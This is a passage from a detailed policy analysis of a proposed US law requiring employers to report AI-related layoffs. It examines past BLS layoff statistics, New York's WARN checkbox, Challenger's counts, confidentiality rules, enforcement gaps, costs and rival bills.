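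Employers found it easier to confirm that work had moved than to count the resulting job losses. The 366 layoffs involved 480 moves of work, and for 98 of those, about 20%, the employer could not say how many separations had resulted. BLS therefore published a range of between 55,122 and 73,217 workers who had lost their jobs because work moved, at home or abroad. The lower number includes only separations that employers specifically linked to a move, while the upper one includes everyone in a layoff where some work had moved.

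The problem had got worse by 2012, when employers could give numbers for only 112 of 187 moves, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs* (2013). A company usually knows whether it has sent work to another country, and that should be easier to establish than whether a job would still exist without AI. Under the Clarity Act, employers would know the questions beforehand and have 30 days to answer, rather than having to answer by telephone. But if employers couldn't give a number for 40% of the moves, BLS should expect many honest employers to have trouble reporting AI's effect on jobs.

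BLS also re-interviewed some employers to check whether they had understood the questions. They had, but the person who usually answered often wasn't the best person to ask, because they could describe the layoff but someone more senior had decided to move the work. BLS told the states to put the offshoring questions to someone else in the company. A Clarity Act form sent to the payroll department could have the same problem, because payroll staff know who left but may not know what the chief executive expected the new software to do.

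### What the program missed

The program covered only workplaces with at least 50 workers. In 2004, these made up 4.6% of employers and 56.2% of employment. The program also missed large cuts that a company spread over time. A firm could have dismissed 40 people every two months, or 240 a year, without triggering an interview. From 2004, budget cuts also removed government and farm employers from the data on longer layoffs.

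Unemployment claims triggered the interviews, so analysts never heard about jobs that companies automated without laying anyone off. The Clarity Act's counts of small layoffs and unfilled positions would capture some of what the interviews missed, at least at the employers it covers.

The older program collected more about the workers, though. It used their unemployment claims to record age, sex, race and place of residence, and it tracked how long they stayed on benefits. In 2012, a quarter of people claiming benefits after automation layoffs were 55 or older, compared with a fifth of all claimants in the program. Researchers could not make the same comparison for AI layoffs using the Clarity Act's four counts.

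BLS ended the program for lack of money. It had already shut the program down in 1992, restarted it in 1995 and suspended it for about two months in the winter of 2002–2003, according to BLS's *The Mass Layoff Statistics Program*. In March 2013, automatic federal spending cuts required BLS to save more than $30 million by the end of September, and it dropped the layoff interviews to protect what it considered its core programs. The Clarity Act's reports could also be vulnerable to a lack of money, since the bill provides none for them.

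Kertai's claim that no law required anyone to track earlier job losses from automation is right in a narrow sense. A 1982 law required the Labor Department to keep statistics on permanent mass layoffs and plant closings, and a 1998 law called for similar data, but neither requirement, as BLS describes them, singled out automation. However, BLS created the program to meet the 1982 requirement, and the interviews recorded automation as a cause. The government therefore tracked some of these losses because Congress had asked for layoff data. It would be more accurate to say that no federal law had required employers to report them. Employers could refuse to answer the analysts' questions, whereas the Clarity Act would require them to report.

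### New York's checkbox

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask about automation on its WARN form, which employers use to announce large layoffs. The form includes a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. If employers tick it, the state asks them to name the technology.

No employer is known to have ticked the box. By February 2026, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) noted that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools. In May, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still reported no notices citing AI as a cause, and Giella reported none in December.

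The zero may be partly accurate, because many layoffs are too small to require a notice. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that a mass layoff generally has to affect at least 250 workers, or at least 25 full-time workers who make up at least a third of the site's workforce. So an accounting firm that replaced six bookkeepers with AI would not have to tell the state.

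However, some AI layoffs do happen in the region. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey, 4% of AI-using service firms reported them. No manufacturers reported any in 2025 or 2026, according to TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* (2026). If 4% of the 162 employers in New York's records had ticked the box, six or seven would have done so. The comparison is rough because the survey also covers northern New Jersey and counts layoffs of any size. But the 162 employers had all made large layoffs, so one might expect AI to come up more often among them than among firms in general.

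The form makes the zero hard to interpret. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but the National Law Review notes that New York never amended the underlying law, so employers may think they can ignore the checkbox. The state hasn't made clear what counts as "technological innovation or automation" or whether it must be the only cause of the job cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". An unsure employer gains nothing by ticking the box and could face awkward questions from workers and reporters if it does.

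An unchecked box on New York's form could mean that automation played no part, that the employer didn't know, or that it preferred not to say. The old layoff interviews recorded employers who didn't know separately from those who refused to answer. New York could make the answers clearer by requiring employers to choose between "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

### How Challenger counts job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by industry, state and reason. Its total of 142,393 cuts attributed to AI for January to November 2026 is the most widely quoted figure on AI layoffs. However, the total counts planned cuts, so some of the people it covers may never be laid off.

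CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, advises traders to treat the monthly *Challenger Report* with caution. The count doesn't distinguish layoffs from jobs that companies plan to eliminate by not replacing people who leave, or cuts planned for next month from cuts planned for years later. It also misses jobs that companies eliminate in small batches. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Under the Clarity Act, cuts from a plan like Procter & Gamble's would appear gradually over four years, and only those made in the United States because of AI would be included.

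Challenger appears to give each cut a single reason. In the first half of 2026, it attributed 101,743 cuts to AI, 82,115 to market and economic conditions, 78,570 to closures and 54,661 to restructuring, according to Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). These and the six other categories in the article add up to 430,225, just below the overall total of 443,604, so there can't be much double counting. But if a company closes an office because of AI, the job cuts have to be counted under either "closures" or "AI".

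The AI category also includes job cuts in which AI does not replace the workers. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) that the budget for these roles is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the roles. If a company dismisses marketing staff to pay for data centers, those layoffs could therefore count towards Challenger's AI total, though not towards the Clarity Act's layoff count.

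Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked AI as a reason for job cuts only since 2023. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 71,825 cuts to AI from then until the end of 2025, 54,836 of them in 2025. The monthly numbers vary widely. Subtracting the eleven-month total from the full-year total leaves only 142 AI cuts for December 2025. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reports 38,579 for May 2026, or 40% of all cuts that month. July to October, the next four months for which totals can be worked out, had fewer than 20,000 AI cuts combined. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, according to the news agency Interfax (2026).

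AI's ability to do people's jobs can't have risen and fallen like that. A few large companies can dominate a month's total, and announcements tend to cluster. A quarterly count of completed layoffs would probably be steadier, though it would still jump whenever a very large employer cut staff.

The rise in AI's share of announced cuts to 21% also overstates the growth in AI cuts. The share was 4.7% in the first eleven months of 2025, so it has more than quadrupled, but the number of AI cuts rose only 2.6 times. The rest of the increase came from a 41% fall in total announced cuts. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts that Challenger attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12% of the total.

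### Why the two counts disagree

The New York filings are evidence that companies elsewhere are using AI as an excuse for job cuts, but they are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan includes them in his list of evidence for this claim. Commentators often compare New York's zero with Challenger's latest total and conclude that somebody must be lying.

Most of the 28,300 New York workers received their notices in 2025, when employers cited AI for 4.7% of the job cuts Challenger counted. At that rate, AI would account for about 1,300 of the New York workers. That estimate is probably too high, because technology companies made about 51,000 of the roughly 55,000 AI cuts announced in 2025, and most were in states such as California and Washington, according to CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*. If AI had been half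 as common a reason in New York as nationally, it would have accounted for about 650 workers, perhaps at only a few companies, which could easily have misunderstood an unclear checkbox.

The lack of New York layoff notices citing AI became harder to explain in 2026. AI was the leading reason for job cuts in Challenger's count in March, April and May, yet a mid-May article in the National Law Review still reported that no such notices were known.

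Amazon's records may not conflict, because a company can predict that AI will shrink its workforce without AI having caused a particular layoff. Its chief executive wrote in 2025 that AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce. In January 2026, Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts, but it didn't choose automation as a reason on its New York forms. Andy Challenger said the January cuts seemed to be due more to over-hiring and removing layers of management than to new technology, according to AI Central's *AI-Washing* (2026). His firm attributed just 7% of that month's 108,435 cuts to AI, or about 7,600, so it can't have counted all of Amazon's cuts as AI-related.

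Employers do, however, have reasons to explain job cuts differently to different audiences. Investors like to hear that AI is saving money, while workers and officials may not. In early 2024, the chief executive of UPS, the delivery company, told investors that new technologies, including AI, had helped make the largest layoffs in the company's history possible. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives hadn't explicitly connected it to the layoffs, Fortune (2024) reported. Both statements could be defended, because if AI lets salespeople write proposals without asking a pricing expert, UPS needs fewer pricing experts but can still say that AI hasn't replaced them.

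When New York's governor announced the plan for the checkbox, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' possible reluctance to admit AI's role in job cuts as an obstacle.

Companies do sometimes attribute job cuts to AI in legal documents. Oracle, a software company, stated in its 2026 annual report that deploying AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Companies file annual reports with the SEC and can face serious legal trouble for misleading investors in them. In the same filing, Oracle disclosed that its worldwide workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, as National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) noted. Oracle reported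 this decline separately from its statement about AI and didn't give the number of jobs lost to AI, which the Clarity Act would require employers to report.

### How common is AI washing?

A company that over-hired during the pandemic has a reason to blame AI for layoffs, because an AI strategy makes its managers look forward-thinking while admitting to over-hiring makes them look careless. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls AI a "very investor-friendly message", as AI Central reported. Ben May of the advisory firm Oxford Economics suspects that some companies present layoffs as good news by pointing to technology instead of past over-hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labor-data company Revelio Labs, told CBS News that for now AI is "a little bit of a front and an excuse".

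Investors have rewarded some companies for embracing AI. Shares in Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced plans to move from footwear into AI. That is an extreme case, and it involved a change of business rather than a layoff, but a chief executive who saw it would have learned that mentioning AI can raise a company's share price.

The evidence that employers have a motive to overstate AI's role in job cuts is stronger than the evidence of how often they do it. May and Simon describe what they suspect, and neither estimates how many of the announced AI cuts had another cause. The research firm Forrester came closer in January 2026, when it found that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI system ready to do the work. It predicted that companies would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI. Researchers could test the prediction by checking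 whether those companies later hired people for the same jobs. A reversed layoff would not prove that a company had been dishonest, since it may have sincerely overestimated its software.

AI has also improved a great deal since Forrester wrote. A company with no AI ready to replace its support staff in January may have had it by November. Andy Challenger said November's AI cuts came partly from consumer products makers and insurers, which tied them to long-term plans for how they would do the work. A manufacturer with a detailed four-year plan is less likely to be AI washing than a struggling start-up that mentions AI once in a press release, although four-year plans often change.

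A simple safeguard would be to ask employers what work the AI now does. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that both Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast say an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes. California's new notices will have to list the job functions that technology is taking over, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026). Employers would find it harder to say falsely that software does the insurance claims work of 120 people than to write "120" on a form, if their remaining staff can see that it doesn't.

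Without such a safeguard, a company that had exaggerated AI's role to investors would probably repeat the exaggeration to BLS. Reporting a much lower number might embarrass it if anyone compared the two, and the bill sets no penalty for a false report. Companies that feared public anger would underreport. The two errors might partly cancel out in the national total, but the detailed figures would still be wrong. Suppose a software company replaced 200 people with AI and reports 500, while a hospital chain replaced 300 and reports none. The total of 500 is correct, but a government that used the figures to allocate retraining money would send all of it to software workers.

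The third premise therefore looks doubtful for the bill as written. The layoff interviews are somewhat encouraging, because most employers cooperated with a government program that gave them little reason to exaggerate or hide anything. But many of them couldn't give the reason for a layoff or the number of jobs that had moved. New York's experience suggests that adding a legal form alone won't fix this, especially if the form is vague. It would be better to combine a required report with follow-up calls by trained BLS staff, who could ask for the right person and record when that person didn't know.

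### Would reporting discourage companies from using AI?

Kertai worries about the effect on companies as well as on the data. He argues that no firm wants to be on a public list of AI-caused layoffs, so some may delay or limit their use of AI to avoid bad publicity. He says this would slow growth, hold down wages and make the United States less competitive. He also thinks singling out AI would encourage people to see it as a destroyer of jobs.

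Many companies already announce AI layoffs voluntarily, so the stigma can't be overwhelming. This only partly answers Kertai, because those companies expect to benefit from the announcements. A hospital or a children's charity might be more reluctant than a software company. The risk of stigma would also depend on whether BLS published figures for individual companies or only for whole industries.

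The stronger reply is that giving up AI to avoid bad publicity would be expensive. Suppose a bank could replace 100 support workers, who cost it $60,000 each per year, with an AI system that costs $1 million a year. Giving up the system would cost the bank $5 million a year. Because the phrase "substantially due to" is undefined, the bank could easily adopt the system and describe the layoffs as a restructuring. If AI's role is as hard to determine as Kertai says, a company that feared stigma could usually defend a report of zero AI-related layoffs, so it would have little need to give up AI. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect inaccurate reports than slower adoption.

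Reporting could still deter a project that was barely worthwhile. If the bank expected to save only $50,000, a few hours with its lawyers and the chance of a hostile news story might be enough to make it drop the project. The economy wouldn't lose much if one company did this, but it could lose more if thousands did.

New York offers little evidence on this. The New York Fed found that AI use rose notably among businesses in its region during a period that overlapped with the state's new checkbox. The checkbox didn't stop companies from adopting AI, but it may have had no effect simply because nobody ticked it. A reporting law that employers took seriously would be a better test.

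The bill might also change how companies adopt AI. A company that wanted to report fewer layoffs could retrain its staff, which many supporters of the bill would welcome. But it could also cut contractors instead of employees, or stop creating new entry-level jobs, neither of which would appear in its counts. The company's report would then look better, while young people looking for a first job would bear more of the harm.

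BLS could fairly easily address Kertai's concern about singling out AI by also asking each employer for its total layoffs and its other main reasons, though this would take employers longer. The old layoff statistics listed automation beside contract completions, bankruptcies and bad weather, so readers could see how small its recorded share was.

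## How the reports would be collected, published and enforced

The sponsors' fourth premise is that the published figures will be good enough to guide policy, at an acceptable cost. That depends largely on BLS, which would have to design the form, collect it from thousands of employers four times a year, check the answers and publish the results.

### From the end of a quarter to publication

For a quarter that ends on March 31, employers would have to report by April 30, and BLS would have to publish by May 30. A full year would look like this:

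| Quarter | Employers report by | BLS publishes by | What BLS publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | April 30 | May 30 | Quarterly summary |
| April–June | July 30 | August 29 | Quarterly summary, net impact for January–June |
| July–September | October 30 | November 29 | Quarterly summary |
| October–December | January 30 | March 1 | Quarterly and annual summaries, net impact for July–December |

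The bill requires the net-impact analysis every second quarter but doesn't specify which quarters, so it could also fall in May and November.

If employers waited until the deadline, BLS would have 30 days to check and analyze their answers. It could easily handle the number of forms. According to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, it already collects payroll data every month from about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, while the Clarity Act would start with around 5,500 listed companies. Interpreting the answers would be harder. If Ashbrook reported 120 layoffs and 190 unfilled positions, somebody at BLS would have to call and ask whether the two numbers overlapped. If one report in five needed a call, BLS would have to make 1,100 calls in about 21 working days, which ten people could do by making about five calls a day each.

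The bill would also require the Labor Department to consult the White House budget office and the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, as it prepares each report. The personnel office could help check what federal agencies reported. It's less clear what the budget office would add, and both consultations would take some of the 30 days.

Late reports would distort the figures. If a retailer with 2,000 AI layoffs filed its form on June 5, the total published in May would be 2,000 too low. BLS routinely revises its monthly payroll count as more employers respond, and it could revise these totals too.

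The half-yearly analysis could be the most informative of the reports, because the bill lets BLS use "any other relevant data" in it. For example, BLS could use its full count of jobs, which comes from unemployment-insurance filings, to see how employment changed in industries that reported many AI layoffs. But BLS publishes that count about five months after each quarter ends. The analysis of January to June would be due on August 29, about when the job counts for March come out and three months before those for June.

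A drafting slip makes it unclear which quarter each quarterly summary would cover. Under the Senate text, it covers the disclosures that employers submitted "during the quarter", but employers would submit their January–March figures in April. Read literally, the text would make the summary due on May 30 cover the October–December figures, submitted in January. BLS would have four months to check those figures, but they would be five months old when published. The sponsors presumably meant the quarter that had just ended, and they could make that clear by changing "during" to "for".

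The first deadline might be impossible to meet. Federal agencies normally need the budget office's approval before they send a form to ten or more people or companies, and the process includes two public comment periods totaling 90 days. If the president signed the bill on February 10, the first reports would be due only 79 days later. The budget office can approve a form faster in an emergency, but BLS would then have little time to test whether employers understood the questions.

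### Using an existing survey

BLS could save money by adding the questions to a survey that it or the Census Bureau already runs. Warner and Hawley suggested JOLTS, an employer survey, in their March 2026 letter and also proposed a special AI supplement to the monthly household survey, as Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* reported. The bill places no duties on households, so only a survey of employers could replace the new form.

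JOLTS would be cheap to adapt, but it isn't designed to count rare events. It samples about 21,000 of the country's roughly 12 million workplaces. Suppose 600 workplaces laid people off because of AI in one month. If every workplace had the same chance of being sampled, BLS would expect to find about one of them (600 × 21,000 / 12,000,000 = 1.05). BLS samples large workplaces more heavily, which would help, but the estimate could still jump whenever one more sampled workplace reported an AI-related layoff. The bill's form would avoid this problem for listed companies because all of them would have to file.

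JOLTS also covers only a sample of workplaces, but the bill would require every covered entity to report. A listed retailer with 600 stores might have two of them in JOLTS, and a listed drug developer with 20 employees might not be in it at all. BLS would have to add the missing companies to the survey or make them file separately.

Another BLS form, the Multiple Worksite Report, might suit the bill better. Every quarter, more than 149,000 employers with several locations use it to report employment and wages at each one. These employers account for about 42% of employment. If BLS added the four AI counts to the form, it would learn where the affected jobs were and what share of each site's workforce they made up. Listed companies with a single location would still need another form.

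The Census Bureau's business survey reaches far more companies than JOLTS, but only about 10% of them answered its recent AI questions. The bureau may also have less money for such work. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, would cut the account that funds the bureau's regular surveys by about $31 million, to $288.5 million, according to The Census Project's *White House Releases Initial Details of Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Proposal* (2026).

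### Could the public see each company's figures?

The bill requires BLS to publish "the data underlying such reports" on its website. It calls for confidential submission and publication procedures for private companies, but not for listed ones. Anyone might therefore be able to look up how many people a listed company had laid off because of AI, which official statistics don't usually allow.

The main law on the subject is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Under *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, an agency that collects data for purely statistical purposes and has pledged to keep them confidential can't release them in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's consent. An official who knowingly breaks this rule can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

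Removing a company's name may not be enough to conceal its identity. U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002) counts data as identifiable if someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity "by either direct or indirect means". If BLS published a row showing that an unnamed software company had cut 4,000 jobs because of AI, anyone who had read about Salesforce's job cuts could make a good guess that it was Salesforce.

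However, CIPSEA protects only data collected under a pledge of confidentiality. The U.S. Code also lets a statistical agency collect data for non-statistical purposes if a law authorizes it, the agency keeps those data distinct, and it warns the public beforehand. BLS could pledge confidentiality, publish only industry totals, and treat those totals as the "underlying data". Or it could announce in advance that it would publish listed companies' answers by name.

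The bill's wording favors publishing names, because its promise of confidentiality to private companies would add little if every company already had it. But "data underlying" a statistical report can also mean the detailed tables behind it, and the bill never mentions naming anyone. BLS could probably defend either publishing or withholding names, though a company or a newspaper might challenge its decision in court.

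Using an existing survey to save money could also keep companies' names secret, even if that wasn't the aim. BLS promises employers that it will use their survey answers only for statistics, so answers about AI on the same survey would normally get the same protection. If the Census Bureau collected the answers, the bill would require it to share them with the Labor Department every quarter. CIPSEA lets the Census Bureau and BLS share business data, but again only for statistical purposes.

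Confidentiality would leave gaps in the tables. Suppose three listed companies in an industry reported 500 AI layoffs between them. If one had reported 200 and knew from the news that the second had made none, it could work out that the third had reported 300. To prevent this, BLS would probably withhold the total or merge the industry with another. It would do so often in fields with few listed companies, such as education.

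Some agencies avoid such gaps by adding small random errors to the numbers they publish. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau from doing this, though the bureau may still merge categories or withhold figures, according to *2026 Midyear Update*, a review of federal statistics for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). The administration wants to move BLS into the Commerce Department, where the same restriction might apply.

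Publishing company names might deter some obvious falsehoods, but it would give companies that fear bad publicity a stronger reason to report zero. Outsiders could rarely prove them wrong. Confidential reporting would probably produce better statistics. If Congress mainly wants to hold individual companies accountable, it should explicitly require publication by name and provide a way to check the reports.

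### What would happen to an employer that didn't report?

The bill contains no penalty for failing to report or for reporting falsely. It gives BLS no power to audit employers and doesn't require employers to keep records of how they reached their numbers. A listed company that ignored the deadline might get a reminder, and the Justice Department could perhaps ask a court to order it to comply, but the bill doesn't provide for that.

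False reports are riskier for a company than missing ones. A general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully give a federal agency materially false information, punishable by up to five years in prison. An insurer that reported no AI layoffs after writing in internal memos that it was replacing 120 people with AI could be prosecuted. But if it had called the same layoffs a restructuring in those memos, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone had lied under such a vague test.

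A pledge of confidentiality would further limit enforcement. CIPSEA doesn't count law enforcement as a statistical purpose, so BLS generally couldn't send a company's report to the SEC, even if it contradicted the company's statements to investors. CIPSEA does let agencies tell law enforcement about false statistical information they receive, for use under laws that punish people for supplying it. One such law covers the Census Bureau, so putting the questions on a Census survey might give prosecutors another option.

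Warner's voluntary bill with Budd is stricter about false data than his mandatory one. It would let the Labor Department seek a court order against a participant that "knowingly and willfully misrepresents" its data, FedScoop reported. It would also require participants to anonymize and aggregate their data, which would avoid much of the uncertainty over names.

The Clarity Act lacks the enforceable recordkeeping rules behind a mandatory survey that BLS already runs. The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects data from about 228,000 workplaces a year, using records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), another part of the Labor Department, requires many employers to keep. When a warehouse worker breaks an arm, for example, the manager enters the injury in a log and later copies the information into the survey. OSHA can inspect the log and fine an employer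 that doesn't keep it properly.

Employers could easily keep a similar log of AI-related job changes. When Ashbrook laid off its call-center workers in May, it could record who made the decision, which system took over the work and whether the jobs would otherwise have continued. The person filling in the July report would then only have to count the entries. The log would also make it harder for the company to change its explanation later to suit a different audience, though AI's role would be no easier to judge.

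The injury survey also separates enforcement from statistics, with OSHA enforcing the recordkeeping rules and BLS compiling the data. If BLS audited companies' AI reports, some employers might become less willing to answer its voluntary surveys. Congress could avoid this by assigning the audits to another office in the Labor Department. Even a few audits might help prevent a repeat of what happened in New York, where no employers reported AI-related layoffs.

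The injury survey is much slower than the Clarity Act's reports would be. BLS scheduled the survey's 2024 results for release in fiscal 2026, which began nine months after 2024 ended. The AI form would be shorter, but it would require employers to make harder judgments, and BLS would have only 60 days after the end of the quarter to report the results.

### What reporting would cost employers

The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates a bill's costs only after a committee approves it, so there is no official figure for the time employers would spend. A rough estimate could assume that 5,000 of the listed companies have little to report and spend five hours a quarter on the form, while the other 500 are large or changing quickly and spend 100 hours a quarter. It could also assume that an hour of staff time costs $75, including benefits.

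| | Companies | Hours per company each quarter | Total hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to report | 5,000 | 5 | 100,000 | $7.5 million |
| Large or changing quickly | 500 | 100 | 200,000 | $15 million |
| Total | 5,500 | | 300,000 | $22.5 million |

A company in the first group would spend $1,500 a year, and a company in the second would spend $30,000. The most uncertain part of the estimate is the number of hours the second group would need. A company that asked its lawyers to review every layoff might need 1,000 hours a quarter. If all 500 companies in that group did so, the total would rise to $157.5 million.

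Listed companies have between about 26 million and 38 million American employees, so the first total comes to less than $1 a year per employee and the second to between $4 and $6. The cost would be higher in the first year, and would also rise if subsidiaries had to file separately or the Labor Department added many private companies. This expense is too small to be a strong objection if the reported figures are useful, but it would still be wasteful if they were mostly guesswork. A precise definition of "substantially due to" would reduce both the guesswork and the lawyers' fees.

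### Does BLS have the money and staff?

BLS has $708.5 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $668 million for 2027. Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), a coalition that supports the agency, wants at least $754 million. Pierson and colleagues found that the 2026 budget is 20.5% smaller than the 2009 budget after inflation, and that staff fell by about a fifth, from 2,321 in 2024 to 1,846 in July 2026.

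BLS has lost staff who would be useful for this program. More than a third of its senior career posts were vacant, and the vacancies were concentrated in work on employment estimates, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. BLS started hiring again in 2026, but most of the advertised jobs were entry-level, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). A new employee could call Ashbrook about its 190 positions, but it takes more experience to design a question that thousands of companies would understand in the same way.

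Fewer people are also answering BLS's questions. Participation in the household survey fell from 88% in 2015 to 68%, according to Groshen (2026), a former BLS commissioner, and reached a record low of 64% in November 2025. The Clarity Act's reports would be mandatory, so nonresponse should be less of a problem, but someone would still have to follow up with companies that didn't file. Erika McEntarfer, another former commissioner, said budget cuts had fallen hardest on the field staff who do this kind of work, according to Mint's *US jobs report* (2026).

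The closest guide to the program's cost is an estimate BLS gave Congress for a new survey of employer-provided training. That survey would cost about $15 million a year, or 2% of the agency's budget, and would cover only one of the Clarity Act's four subjects. The bill's form would be much simpler, so it might cost less. Pay and benefits at BLS average about $180,000 per full-time position, so the ten people making follow-up calls would cost about $1.8 million a year. Software, analysts and the rules for private companies would add to that.

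Without new money, BLS would have to take the funds from other work. In fiscal 2027, it plans to prioritize its main economic indicators and data that a law requires or uses. If the Clarity Act passed, its reports would be among those priorities, and other work would have to shrink. BLS has already proposed saving $14.5 million by suspending work on a new generation of its long-running survey of young people. In their March letter, Warner and Hawley asked for AI questions in the same family of surveys. These surveys follow people through their careers and could show what happens to young workers whose first jobs disappear.

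The fourth premise is therefore easier to defend on cost than on whether the figures would be usable. Employers could afford to fill out the form, and $15 million a year is a modest sum for Congress. But the bill doesn't provide that money, and a short-staffed agency with 30 days to check vague answers would probably publish many of them unchanged. The totals might still give early warning of a sharp rise in AI layoffs, but they wouldn't be reliable enough for deciding how to divide retraining money among industries.

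People would also have to trust the agency that published the reports. President Trump dismissed BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, accusing her without evidence of manipulating the numbers. He nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, then withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran the agency until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, 51 to 47 on August 7, 2026. Mutikani reported that there was no evidence of manipulation since the dismissal, and that BLS had continued to publish unwelcome figures. A few hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, BLS announced the largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal.

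The number of AI layoffs would be an especially sensitive statistic for an administration that opposes stricter AI regulation. New guidance on the phrase "substantially due to" could halve the number without anyone falsifying data. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change in methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance and publish the supporting research. If BLS applied that promise to its guidance on AI layoffs, outsiders could at least see when a new definition had lowered the total.

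## Other bills and agreements that would collect the information differently

Congress has already told BLS to track AI's effect on jobs. A directive attached to the 2026 federal budget called for data "including job loss, creation, and displacement", according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The March 2026 letter from Warner, Hawley and seven other senators followed up on that directive. The Clarity Act would require employers to count the jobs affected. Two other Senate bills, a New York bill and a set of agreements between the Labor Department and private organizations would collect the data differently, and most of them rely on information that is easier to provide.

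| | Who reports | What they report | How often | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Act | Listed companies, federal agencies, some private companies | Layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI | Every quarter | Compulsory, but no penalty |
| PREPARE Act: layoff notices | Employers announcing a mass layoff | AI's share of the job losses | With each notice | Compulsory, but no new penalty |
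| PREPARE Act: data sharing | AI developers and companies that use AI | AI adoption and use | Statistics every six months | Voluntary |
| Workforce Transparency Act | AI providers and their business customers | What people use AI for | Yearly report to Congress | Voluntary |
| Labor Department agreements | 41 organizations | Data related to AI and jobs | Recurring analyses | Voluntary |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Listed companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees | Jobs and hours lost or gained due to AI, unfilled positions, how they use AI | Every year | Up to $500 a day |

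Some help for workers wouldn't depend on any of these reports. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden proposed letting people collect unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as now, after a sharp rise in unemployment, CBS News reported. The government already measures unemployment, and the benefits would be the same whether AI or a recession had caused the rise. The cause matters for retraining, because jobs lost in a recession may come back and automated ones probably won't.

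### The PREPARE Act

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) in December 2025 and leads it with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. Banks chairs the Senate subcommittee that held a hearing on the bill on July 29, 2026, and Hickenlooper is the subcommittee's senior Democrat. At the hearing, Banks said existing statistics too often fail to show how tasks within occupations are changing, according to Roll Call. One witness, Ken Clark of the workforce group EmployIndy, said AI was "reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing".

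The bill's survey questions follow from that view. AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025) would give the Census Bureau and BLS a year to add or improve AI questions in five surveys, including the monthly household survey and the two business surveys that already cover AI. The questions would cover the types of AI in use, the tasks and occupations most affected, and changes in the time work takes or its quality. Kertai wants the government to measure much the same things.

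JOLTS isn't among the five surveys, and the required topics don't include layoffs or hiring. A bank could answer all the new questions and report that AI now drafts its loan letters without disclosing that the bank had dismissed the people who used to draft them.

The agencies could limit the questions to language models, so nobody would have to decide whether an old fraud filter counts as AI. But the bill authorizes no extra money for the questions, so BLS would have to find the funds elsewhere, as it would under the Clarity Act.

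The bill would collect information about layoffs by changing the WARN Act. If AI was "a substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to say so in its notice, describe the AI, estimate the percentage of the job losses due to AI, and list any retraining it had tried first. The Labor Department would have 300 days to explain how employers should make these judgments, and the requirements would apply only to notices given at least a year after enactment. The Clarity Act requires no such guidance and gives employers no such preparation time.

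A percentage also works for layoffs with more than one cause. The company that cut 20 invoice jobs, 13 of them arguably because of AI, could report 65% if its layoff were large enough to require a notice. The bill would accept a good-faith estimate, which is fair to employers who are unsure but makes a careless figure hard to challenge.

Most layoffs are too small for this rule. Under federal law, a mass layoff generally has to affect at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 who make up at least a third of the site's workforce. If Ashbrook's 120 call-center workers had shared a site with 880 colleagues, they would have been only 12% of the workforce, and Ashbrook would not have had to give notice.

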